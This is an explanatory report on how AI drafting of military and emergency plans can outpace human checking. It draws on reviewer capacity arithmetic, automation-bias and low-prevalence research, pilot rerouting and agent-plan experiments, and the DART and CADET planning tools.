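# When AI drafts complex plans faster than people can check them

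## What checking a plan involves and why faster drafting strains it

Military staffs and emergency managers work from plans, which are sets of actions, with timings, resources and assumptions, meant to reach a stated goal. After planners draft a plan, somebody checks whether it would work, whether it is lawful and whether it rests on true information. A commander or an elected official then approves, changes or rejects it. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, have made drafting very fast, but checking a plan still takes an expert's time. In the US Air Force's trials of AI-drafted strike options, drafting took seconds.

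In a hypothetical county, forecasters expect the river to flood tomorrow. The emergency manager asks a language model for an evacuation plan and within a minute has forty pages of bus routes, pickup times, shelters and fuel deliveries. The plan reads well. The manager asks for four alternatives and gets them. The county employs one person who knows the roads and one who knows the hospitals. At ten in the morning, they have two hundred pages to check before the buses start at noon.

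Much of the difficulty of checking a plan comes from how its parts depend on each other. *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manual for state and local planners, gives the example of refuelling vehicles during a large evacuation. Planners need a site, a supplier, a way to pump the fuel, somebody to control traffic and somebody to collect stalled cars. For each task, FEMA wants them to know what the action is, who is responsible, when it starts, how long it takes, what comes before it, what comes after it and which resources it needs. A plan with 200 tasks therefore contains about 1,400 of these details, and changing one can make several others wrong.

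### Four kinds of check

A plan is internally consistent if its parts agree. If the county's plan sends the same twenty buses to two neighbourhoods at two o'clock, a careful reader can find the conflict from the plan alone, and so can a program that tests the schedule against explicit rules.

A plan is feasible if the available forces and supplies are enough to carry it out. The bus schedule may have no contradictions and still need thirty drivers when the county has only eighteen. The checker needs a current list of drivers, as well as the plan, to catch this.

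Checking whether the information is true is harder, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Suppose the main route crosses a bridge that the highway department closed last month. A reader could not discover this by studying the forty pages. Someone has to call the highway department or drive out to the bridge.

A plan is fit for purpose if it does what the commander or the community wants. The county's plan could be consistent, feasible and accurate and still leave the nursing home until evening, because the manager asked for the most people moved per hour. Only someone who knows what the county's leaders care about will object to that.

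Software speeds up some of these checks much more than others. It can help a great deal with the double-booked buses but hardly at all with the nursing home. Planners also have no quick test like running code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists long-horizon planning among the tasks where AI agents struggle most, because there is no ground truth for checking that a plan is the best one, and early errors compound at every later step.

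### How plans get approved

Military staffs do much of their checking while they draft. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) starts with mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the higher command wants, what limits apply, and what it has to assume because it does not know. An assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and planners may not assume away a strong enemy. They then sketch several courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying out the task.

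Planners test every sketch for viability. They ask whether it is possible with the time, space and resources they are likely to have, whether the gain is worth what it would take to achieve, whether the sketch is complete and follows doctrine, whether it differs enough from the other options, and whether it accomplishes the mission. If a sketch fails any of these checks, the staff repairs or drops it, and the commander does not see the failed version. No separate part of the test covers whether the information behind the sketch is true. That falls largely to intelligence work and to a reconnaissance team, which NATO wants in the area early, partly to confirm key assumptions.

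The staff next works out which forces would do what and whether they could arrive in time. It also wargames the surviving options against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses, though only "whenever time permits". The commander hears a recommendation and can accept it, modify it, merge it with another or order a new one. The staff writes up the choice as a concept of operations and then as a detailed operation plan, which subordinate commands use to write their own plans and orders.

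An emergency plan passes through more organisations. FEMA describes a planning team that includes members from organisations such as the fire service, police, hospitals and utilities. The team separates verified facts from assumptions, which planners accept as true when they lack facts. It compares at least two courses of action. It lists the resources each task needs before looking at what the county owns, so that shortfalls are visible. Many teams also bring in outside experts at this point, because outsiders find it easier to challenge local assumptions. The final draft goes to the organisations that would carry it out, and reviewers judge it for adequacy (which includes valid assumptions), feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance with guidance. An elected official then approves the plan, which is later tested in exercises.

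A higher level of government may also review the plan. In California, the state's emergency office, Cal OES, assigns regional staff and subject experts to read county plans. They may contact the county with questions and minor suggestions, then send recommendations for the next update, according to the office's *Emergency Plan Review Crosswalk*.

In both procedures the drafters find many errors by drafting. A logistics officer who calls a port to ask how much cargo it can unload in a day checks a fact while writing a line of the plan, and will remember later that the port was the weak point. When a machine writes the draft, perhaps nobody has made that call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly observes that in a large organisation neither the AI agent writing software nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, so the reviewer lacks the necessary evidence unless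 it was recorded along the way. The reviewer of a machine-drafted plan may have to redo some of the original staff work.

Military planners were short of time even before AI could draft plans. When several headquarters plan in sequence, NATO advises each to take no more than a third of the available time to reach the commander's decisions, so that subordinates can also plan and prepare. According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a US Army handbook, planning time is often extremely limited in both operations and training, and units short of time often leave out steps.

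### The claim that checking is quicker

One could reasonably expect AI drafting to relieve this pressure. In Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent American group, argued that a language model trained on doctrine, intelligence and other verified sources could help write detailed operational plans. They did not want the model to carry out the plans, and they insisted that at least one well-trained person always check the draft. They conceded that checking would be slower than full automation, but argued that staff would still save a lot of time because checking a plan takes far less time than writing one from scratch.

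For a single plan this is probably right, even allowing for some repeated staff work. If a staff needs two days to write a plan and two hours to check one, a machine draft saves nearly two days. Problems start when drafting takes almost no effort and people ask for ten times as many plans. Slow drafting used to keep down the number of plans that reached reviewers, though no one had set a limit.

### The capacity arithmetic

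Suppose drafters submit L plans an hour, a proper check takes t hours, and n reviewers share the work. Each hour's plans bring L × t hours of checking with them, and the reviewers can supply n hours. Review keeps up only if

n ≥ L × t

When that fails, a backlog grows if the reviewers insist on proper checks, or the time per check shrinks to n/L if they insist on clearing the queue.

This example uses hypothetical figures and assumes that reviewers never reject a sound plan. Four reviewers receive two plans an hour and spend two hours on each, so they just keep up. Half of the plans are flawed, meaning that they contain an error serious enough that nobody should approve them unchanged. The catch rate, the share of flawed plans that a check finds, is 1 − exp(−t), where t is the number of hours spent checking each plan. One hour finds 63% of flawed plans, and each further hour finds 63% of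 those still undetected, so two hours find 86%. Drafting software then raises the flow to 20 plans an hour and reduces the flawed share to one in ten. To keep up, the same four reviewers can spend only 12 minutes on each plan.

| Illustration | Slow drafting | Fast drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Plans submitted per hour | 2 | 20 |
| Time per check | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Flaw rate | 50% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 86% | 18% |
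| Flawed plans passed per hour | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| Flawed plans passed, as a share of all submitted | 7% | 8% |
| Flawed plans passed, as a share of all approved | 12% | 8% |

The number of flawed plans passed per hour is L times the flaw rate times the share of flawed plans that the check misses. It has risen twelvefold, although the drafts are five times less likely to be flawed. For a commander whose forces carry out every approved plan, as they might with a list of strikes, this is the number that matters. About thirteen flawed plans now pass in an eight-hour shift, up from one. With 12-minute checks, the software's flaw rate would have to fall below 1% to bring the number back to its old level.

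An official who will act on only one approved plan should care instead about the share of approved plans that are flawed. Faster drafting has lowered that share from 12% to 8%, which makes this official somewhat safer.

The share of all submitted plans that are flawed but still get approved measures drafting and review together. It has hardly changed, so an office that tracked only this figure would see no cause for alarm. A decision maker can judge the review itself by its catch rate. Under slow drafting, approval cut the chance that a plan was flawed from 50% to 12%. Under fast drafting, it cuts the chance from 10% to 8%, so the reviewers' approval adds very little to what the commander already knew about the software. This is close to sign-off without scrutiny, in which a person approves a plan without examining it enough to find its errors.

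Keeping the two-hour check would take 40 reviewers. With four, the backlog would grow by 18 plans an hour unless somebody limited how many plans drafters could submit.

The smooth curve overstates the value of short checks in one respect, because it treats every minute of review as useful, when a real check takes time to get going. Twelve minutes may not be enough to read forty pages, let alone to call the highway department about the bridge, so errors that can't be found from the document alone are likely to be the first ones missed. On the other hand, some flaws are obvious at a glance, and reviewers can spend their hours on the plans that could do the most harm.

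Thinner checks are much harder to notice than a growing backlog, because the queue is empty and every plan has a signature. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for human review that the volume of machine output has made superficial, and warn that it can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. They recommend capping each reviewer's load and recording how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the machine and how many planted errors they find. The strain also affects software review. Jarmak notes that review capacity in large software organisations was scarce before AI agents began to submit changes.

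### Why attention falls as well as time

Experiments on human attention give reason to think that the value of a minute of checking depends on who drafted the plan and how many flaws there are to find. The discussion so far has assumed that it depends on neither.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. The psychologist Linda Skitka tested it in *Automation*, a report for NASA, using a simplified flight simulator and 80 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

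On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never did. On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not following it out of blind faith. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that Skitka and her co-workers' explanations include the appeal of saving effort and a tendency to slacken when a computer shares the task, much as people do in a group.

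The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, so the experiment isn't an argument for removing it. But it does undermine the hope that a person working with a machine will catch its mistakes, even with a reliable independent check on the same screen. Reacting to gauges within seconds is very different from reading a plan, so the students' percentages can't be applied to officers.

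The number of flaws matters too. In visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it experimentally in 2005. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the team cut the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect, and it is hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

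Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see how searchers change when targets are rare. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change, but they became much readier to answer "absent". After many searches with nothing to find, they wanted more evidence before saying that they had found something. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and that the true effect is smaller than the average.

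In the illustration, better software cut the flaw rate from 50% to 10%. That fall is within the range that Caruso and colleagues studied, although most of their evidence comes from even rarer targets, at 2% to 5%. If plan reviewers behave at all like people searching images, the better drafts would themselves push the catch rate below 18%. The effect may be weaker for plan reviewers, because the shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right, and plan reviewers seldom find out so soon.

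Why people miss rare targets is also somewhat disputed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If that is right, shorter sessions might help a reviewer who has just read thirty sound plans in a row. But if the reviewer's threshold for flagging a problem has risen, they would still approve the next plan too readily even when rested.

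## Pilots, dispatchers and ordinary users checking plans a computer proposed

People who watch gauges or search X-rays look for one thing at a time, but someone checking a plan also has to compare it with alternatives and consider what would happen if an assumption failed. A few experiments have tested plan checking more directly, by giving people a computer-drafted plan and recording what they did with it. The most detailed one used airline pilots.

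### Rerouting flights around storms

Aircraft often have to leave their planned route because a storm has grown or moved. The new route is a small plan of waypoints, altitudes, arrival times and fuel, based on a weather forecast that may be wrong. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights with an experimental tool that showed the weather on a map. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

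Ten pilots could only sketch routes. They clicked on waypoints, and the computer calculated the fuel, timing and best altitudes. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The last ten had both of these tools and also saw, from the start, a computer-suggested route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. They were told they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. All 30 had access to the same weather data.

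The researchers picked the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. It treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, and the program would find one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw the suggestion first. These groups are too small to settle much, because a gap as wide as one against four would turn up about 30% of the time even if the tool had made no difference.

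The flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, gives firmer evidence that the tool changed what pilots did. The computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route took it, as did nine of the ten who saw it first, but only two of the sketching pilots drew the same one. Six of the sketching pilots stayed further from the storm, and some of them talked about what they would do if it moved north. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance. It did no harm in this case because all of these routes were reasonable.

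On another flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's suggestions helped. Pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms, and the southern route looked easier on the map but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers had never opened the wind map. Of the 20 pilots with access to computed routes, 19 went north. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went so far around the storms that he would have used 24% more fuel than on the sensible western route. Without the computer's suggestions, a few pilots would have avoided a dangerous route, but others would have chosen wasteful ones.

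Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, reported on 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff on the ground who plan flights and follow their progress. The researchers concluded that a suggestion shown while people are still working out the problem for themselves affects how they assess the situation and weigh the alternatives. A poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision.

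### Why experienced pilots accepted a poor route

On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion first also worked out a route in a different general direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for a route. Having one route already on the screen probably made it easier to draw a second. These pilots did more comparing than anyone else, which doesn't fit the idea that they trusted the computer and stopped thinking, but four of them still chose the eastern route.

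Several participants looked at the computer's eastern route, drew a western one, and found that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the western route. They rejected it for that single drawback and went back to the eastern route by default. They showed no sign of having considered what would happen if the storms on either side of the eastern route shifted. One pilot who chose the eastern route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one.

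Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation and found a better one in the Portland flight. A pilot who sketched a route had to build it one leg at a time. At a waypoint north of the storm, he zoomed in to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going. At that scale he could see how close the shorter leg came to the storm, which led him to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to computed routes looked at the finished route on a national map, where it appeared to clear the storm, so they checked the time and fuel and accepted it.

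Those 18 pilots could have zoomed in too, but nothing in their task required it. A logistics officer who calls a port while drafting a plan is like the sketching pilots, because drafting forces both to answer a question that a reader of the finished plan can easily skip. The problem is more specific than lack of effort, so telling reviewers to be careful may not help much.

Sketching a route didn't guarantee a good choice either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route built it by picking the best next waypoint each time, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said later that west was clearly better. The researchers rejected the general rule that people will avoid bad plans as long as they stay involved in making them.

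They recommended that the computer find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them, since choosing between two routes would give the pilot a reason to look at the data. They also wanted the program to warn about routes close to a developing storm, or not suggest them, and they proposed that pilots and dispatchers check each other's routes. They tested none of these ideas in the experiment, and they warned that people might fixate on the options offered and miss a better one. The same could happen to the county's emergency manager, who asked for four alternative evacuation plans. If all four send buses over the closed bridge, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

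The flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans had no single right route. Passing north of an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting toward that route. Ten of the 30 pilots went south for extra safety. A program that minimises distance cannot account for how much extra time and fuel a particular crew would accept for a wider margin, so some rejections of a computed plan reflect different priorities rather than errors on either side.

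### Letting the person draft first

One response is to have the person draft the plan and the program check it. The program waits until the person has taken a step or finished a draft, then flags anything that conflicts with its own rules or calculations. Because it doesn't propose an answer, it can't anchor the person on a poor one. If it misses something, the person has at least worked through the problem.

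The researchers behind the flight studies also worked on this design in medicine. Smith's *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists a 1999 evaluation by Guerlain and colleagues of an "interactive critiquing" aid for laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood. Laboratories have fairly settled procedures for this, so a program has a firm basis for flagging a skipped step. Only some parts of a plan offer such a basis. A critiquing program could flag the county's double-booked buses, but someone would have to tell it about the bridge. If it treated forecasts as certain, as the flight program did, it would not have flagged the eastern route.

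The larger drawback is that having the machine criticize plans instead of drafting them gives up most of the time that machine drafting saves. A staff that needs two days to write a plan still needs about two days, though the plan is better. That may be worthwhile for a plan that many lives depend on, but it doesn't help someone who wants twenty options by noon.

In a less demanding version, people make only an initial decision before they see the machine's. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on this and similar measures, such as making people wait before they see the recommendation. These measures get people to think harder about the machine's answer, but people dislike them and get no help during the part of the work they do alone. Nearly all studies on this kind of recommendation used simple, artificial tasks and people with no special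 training.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to help pilots while preserving their independent thinking. They put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines in a flight simulator and had them decide where to divert in an emergency. Some used software that recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Others used software that made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

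Pilots who had the running hints could prepare before anything happened, for example by choosing an airport to use if something urgent came up. Those who also received recommendations could use them to confirm a choice they had made themselves. The researchers found that the hints helped pilots think beyond what the software covered, and that hints and recommendations together led to faster decisions. So a person can form a view first without losing time, provided the software helps early enough. A similar tool for a planning staff would keep showing closed roads and missing drivers while the staff is still thinking, and draft a full plan only afterwards.

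Some pilots did this unprompted, ignoring the software's recommendations until they had reached their own decision and then checking whether the two matched. In medicine, Zhang and colleagues describe a tool by Lindvall and colleagues that guides pathologists to parts of an image that may contain a tumour without showing them the program's conclusion. The tool is set to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged areas can be fairly confident that the rest contains no tumour.

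The diversion study also offers limited evidence about time pressure. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots tended to consider only the first airport on the list. After an engine failure, which left them somewhat more time, they tended to look at the first few. When the destination airport closed an hour before landing, they relied more on options they had thought of themselves. Several pilots attributed the difference to urgency, but the scenarios also differed in other ways and always came in the same order, so the study can't isolate the effect of time pressure. The results still suggest that a reviewer with 12 minutes for each plan might stop looking for alternatives well before giving up on reading the plan.

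Thinking of other options mattered in the airport closure scenario. The destination was Hamburg, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to it. The software did not account for every other Hamburg-bound flight also needing a runway. In the real closure that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Pilots in a focus group held before the experiment raised this problem unprompted. The software's table of runways, weather and fuel would not have shown it.

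### Ordinary users editing an AI agent's plan

None of these flight tools used a language model. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans from an AI agent, a language model that can use other software to carry out tasks. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote numbered steps for an everyday task and then carried them out in a simulation. The 248 participants, recruited online, each worked through six tasks, three with sound plans and three with flawed ones.

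About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent acted on them. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent took it. That gave four groups, including one that could do neither. Everyone earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

Editing made the plans slightly worse. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, and the agent's originals averaged 3.8, compared with 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so lack of participation doesn't explain the drop. They damaged good plans more than they repaired bad ones. The three sound plans started at 5 and fell to averages between 4.3 and 4.8.

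Editing did improve one flawed plan, for a pair of currency trades. The agent had put both trades into a single step, but it could take only one action per step, so the second trade never went through. The task failed every time without editing and succeeded 10% to 13% of the time with it. Most participants left the error in place, although a tutorial had explained how the steps worked. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

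The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor step in later, and how often the agent then got the task right.

| Task | Agent's plan | Users who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
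| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm setting | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these users trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost no help in telling the two apart. If reviewers approve flawed and sound plans at the same rate, the share of flawed plans is the same after review as before, however long the review takes.

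The table also shows why trust in a plan is hard to grade. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it usually worked, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The Japan plan was sound, but the task nearly always failed because the agent then picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Users were most clearly wrong about the currency trades, where nine in ten trusted a plan that could not work. But the error in that plan broke a formatting rule, which a program could check far more reliably than a person.

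Being able to edit plans did not make people better at judging them. In all four groups, people's decisions to trust or distrust a plan were right about half the time. Editing raised the mental effort they reported and lowered their confidence. Their doubts had little to do with which plans were flawed, so a manager who took reviewers' effort and doubts as signs of careful review might be misled.

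People did somewhat better when they could watch the agent act. On the Japan task, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when users could correct each action, because they could see the specific itinerary and compare it with the request, but most still missed the conflict. He and colleagues suggest letting the agent simulate the whole task first, so that people can revise the plan after seeing the result. Military staffs wargame their options for much the same reason.

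### Whether trained staff would do better

The percentages from the study by He and colleagues shouldn't be applied to a trained headquarters staff working on a real operation. The participants were members of the public, paid about £8 an hour to check plans for simulated errands such as setting an alarm or booking a flight. The researchers also used a language model that was already old when they published, and current models make far fewer mistakes.

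The objection is weaker against the flight studies. The pilots were experts doing a familiar part of their job, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relation between their performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. In the errands experiment, people who had used automated assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had got the result right. These findings suggest that general experience is not enough, but they don't show that training is useless, since neither study trained anyone to find errors in computed plans.

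The pilots also knew that a bad choice would not send a real aircraft into a storm, and real responsibility may make people stricter. Fortune (2021) reported that when Alaska Airlines tried out software that suggests more efficient routes, its dispatchers accepted only about a third of the suggestions. Dispatchers have a legal duty to make the final decision on a flight plan, and some were uncomfortable with the weather on the suggested route.

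However, a high rejection rate doesn't show that the dispatchers caught the poor routes. They may have turned down many good routes out of caution or habit and still accepted a poor one. Checking this would require knowing which suggestions were poor, as the researchers did in the laboratory. An organisation that tracks only how often its staff overrule the machine can't tell whether they are reviewing its suggestions carefully or simply distrust it.

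The experiments were also easier than real review in some ways. Half of the agent's plans were flawed, and the computer's route was poor on one of the four flights. Reviewers who use good drafting software will see serious errors far less often, and may miss a larger share of them because of the low-prevalence effect. The plans were also short, since a reroute is a single line on a map, while an evacuation plan may have 200 tasks.

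The main limitation of these experiments is that nobody faced a queue of plans. The pilots in the storm study replanned four flights, those in the diversion study made three decisions, and the online participants checked six plans. None of the experiments varied the number of plans per person or the time limit for the same plan. Their results show that people can miss serious flaws in a machine's plan even when they have only a handful to check, but not how much more they would miss with thirty. The participants also made their decisions alone, whereas specialists on a staff may each catch a different error, or may each assume that somebody else has checked.

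## Three earlier planning tools: DART, CADET and the wildfire decision system

Military staffs and fire services tried planning software on their own work long before language models could draft a plan. DART, a tool from 1990, tested whether ships and aircraft could carry a force overseas in time. CADET, from about ten years later, expanded a commander's sketch into a timed battle plan. The Wildland Fire Decision Support System guides American fire managers through a decision and records their reasons. A person still made the decision in each case, but the software changed what that person checked and when.

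### DART and the deployment list

To send an army overseas, US planners build a deployment list called time-phased force and deployment data. Each line covers a unit or a load of cargo and gives its size and type, where it starts, how it travels, which ports or airfields it passes through and when it should arrive. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) puts a medium-sized list at about 7,000 lines and a large one at 40,000.

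Nobody can tell from reading the list whether the available ships, aircraft and ports can deliver everything on time. Two divisions may each have a sensible schedule but need the same port in a week when it can unload only one of them. Planners therefore ran computer simulations that checked the list against the available transport.

These simulations existed before DART, but after running one, planners often waited days before they could change the plan in response. According to Berliner and colleagues, creating or changing a list often took longer than the crisis it was meant for lasted.

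DART put the list, an editor and the simulations on one workstation. BBN, a technology company, built it with several partners for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A planner could call up every line with a common type of error, or every line that used a particular port, and change them all with one command. The planner then entered the number and types of ships and aircraft, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. After the simulation ran, graphs compared deliveries with requirements and each port's workload with its capacity. If a port was overloaded, the planner could send some of the cargo elsewhere and run the simulation again.

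So DART sped up the feasibility check as well as the editing. Berliner and colleagues wrote that the time between a simulation and a revised plan had fallen from days to minutes. They also set two targets, which were requirements rather than measured results. Planners had to be able to edit and refine a medium-sized list within six hours in crisis conditions, and a crisis staff should be able to analyse three courses of action within two hours. Six hours for 7,000 lines is about three seconds a line, so planners could meet the first target only by changing lines in groups and letting the software find many of the errors.

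A later history of the research programme, BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), reports that DART cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. That is a much smaller gain than from days to minutes, probably because the two figures measure different things. Planners could rerun a simulation almost at once, but they still had to decide what to try, interpret the results and agree on changes with other headquarters. Berliner and colleagues thought that the main limit on plan analysis was now the planner's ability to use the new tools. Both figures come from DART's developers, not from an independent test.

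At the end of 1992, DART could not yet generate a full deployment list from a short description of the main forces, though its developers planned to add that function. According to BBN, they had tried out the idea in early 1992 in a demonstration at US Central Command, where one program helped planners produce several high-level plans, another expanded them into a detailed deployment list, and DART tested whether the available transport could carry it.

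### DART in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States began sending troops to Saudi Arabia within days, without a finished plan for the operation. *Army Experiences with Deployment Planning in Operation Desert Shield* (Stucker and Kameny, 1993), a study by the research organisation RAND, describes planners building the deployment list while the first units were already on the move. Central Command needed 15 to 20 days to produce its first really useful database.

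BBN and its partners installed an early version of DART at US Transportation Command in the middle of that August and spent the autumn adapting it to the crisis. Transportation Command and the US headquarters in Europe used it over the winter. The benefits Stucker and Kameny describe are modest. DART helped both headquarters track how many ships they needed for the second wave of deployments, and was handy for making daily backups of part of the database.

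Staff at both headquarters also valued DART's ability to find missing or inconsistent data, because the military's main planning network did very little error checking. They corrected each error in DART and then again in the main network, because they were afraid that uploading their copy of the list would overwrite valid entries. One headquarters in Europe had uploaded its own copy and erased the dates and locations that another had just entered.

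A feasibility check can rest on a wrong assumption, as one estimate from the same months shows. Officials asked Transportation Command whether it could move two heavy divisions, an armoured cavalry regiment and their support units from Germany to Saudi Arabia by 15 January 1991. It answered that it could, if it had enough ships and aircraft. But it had assumed the move would start immediately, and the president did not announce the deployment until several weeks later. Much of the cargo arrived several weeks late.

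Stucker and Kameny do not say whether Transportation Command used DART for this estimate. Using DART would have made little difference, because a faster simulation with the same start date would have produced the same wrong estimate. To catch the error, someone had to ask whether the start date was realistic.

Planners also had to find out what the units would really bring. For the deployments from Europe, they started with standard figures for each type of unit. Supply officers then counted and measured their units' vehicles and equipment, and staff needed five days to type the results into the main network. Early estimates of the cargo were still off by about a million square feet, or 5% to 10%.

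The airlift command had a similar problem with units leaving the United States. Its procedures relied on each unit confirming its passengers and cargo in the database five days ahead, but few units knew that early what they would take. So the command telephoned each unit about two days before its scheduled departure to ask whether it would be ready. DART could not speed up these counts and calls. Its developers did foresee that easier access to the data might create a need for better data.

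### How CADET expanded a sketch

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, wrote most of the plan itself, whereas DART's planners tested lists that people had built. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe how CADET worked and how they tested it. The work is older than the publication date suggests. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016), a second account of the main experiment, cites papers from 2002.

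A US Army staff usually receives a course of action as a map sketch and a short statement, for example that a task force will attack along a certain route and destroy an enemy battalion. Three or four officers then spend two to eight hours working out the supporting tasks, routes, timing, likely losses and supplies, and how the enemy might respond. They record the result in a synchronisation matrix, a large table with time periods across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side, and do much of their checking as they fill it in.

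CADET started from an electronic version of the sketch, with two to 20 high-level tasks. Its rules, which drew on military experts' knowledge, broke each task into smaller ones. For example, if the task was to lay a minefield, CADET checked whether the unit was close enough and had enough mines, and added a move or a resupply if necessary. It added 10 to 20 activities at a time, then assigned them to units and time slots, chose routes, and estimated losses and supplies before expanding the next group.

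CADET dealt with the enemy in a similar way. When one friendly unit had to pass through another's lines, it looked for enemy artillery within range, assumed the artillery would fire, and added tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It stopped after an action, a reaction and a counteraction, because the designers found that planning further added detail without making the plan more useful. The finished plan often had up to 500 actions and took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop.

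If CADET found a conflict, such as a unit that could not arrive in time, it usually finished the plan and highlighted the conflict rather than going back to look for a better plan. Kott and colleagues chose this design because officers could often resolve a conflict using knowledge the program lacked, or decide that the risk was worth taking.

The highlighting pointed officers to problems that the rules covered, but not to errors in the data, such as a mapped bridge that no longer existed. The estimates of whether the plan would work were not an independent check, because they came from the same rules and data as the plan.

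Users could also expand the plan about ten tasks at a time and make changes as they went. They typically did this only a few times before they trusted the program and had it write the whole plan at once. They then saw only the finished plan, just as the pilots saw only a finished route on a national map.

### Officers grade the plans blind

To test the quality of CADET's plans, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attack scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the matrices that human staffs had written for them. They had CADET plan the same attacks from the same sketches. A retired Army officer reviewed CADET's matrices and changed or deleted no more than 2% to 3% of the entries in each.

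The researchers then made two versions of every matrix, so that judges could not tell from the style whether staff or CADET had written it. In one copy of each staff matrix, they standardised the terms and corrected the spelling to make it look computer-made. They added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to one copy of each CADET matrix. That gave 20 packages, each with the sketch, the statement and one matrix. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels from the Army and Marines, graded four packages each, and no judge saw the same scenario twice.

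The judges graded each plan from 1 to 10, once for correctness and feasibility and once for completeness and thoroughness, where 5 meant typical current quality. They also described in words how each plan compared with the plans they usually saw. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.

CADET was much faster than the staffs. It ran for less than two minutes per plan, and the retired officer spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing the result, about 0.4 person-hours in total. The researchers estimated that the staffs spent about 16 person-hours per plan, or 40 times as much. They had no records of the original sessions, so they relied on estimates from people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises. They also left out the time it took to enter the sketch into CADET.

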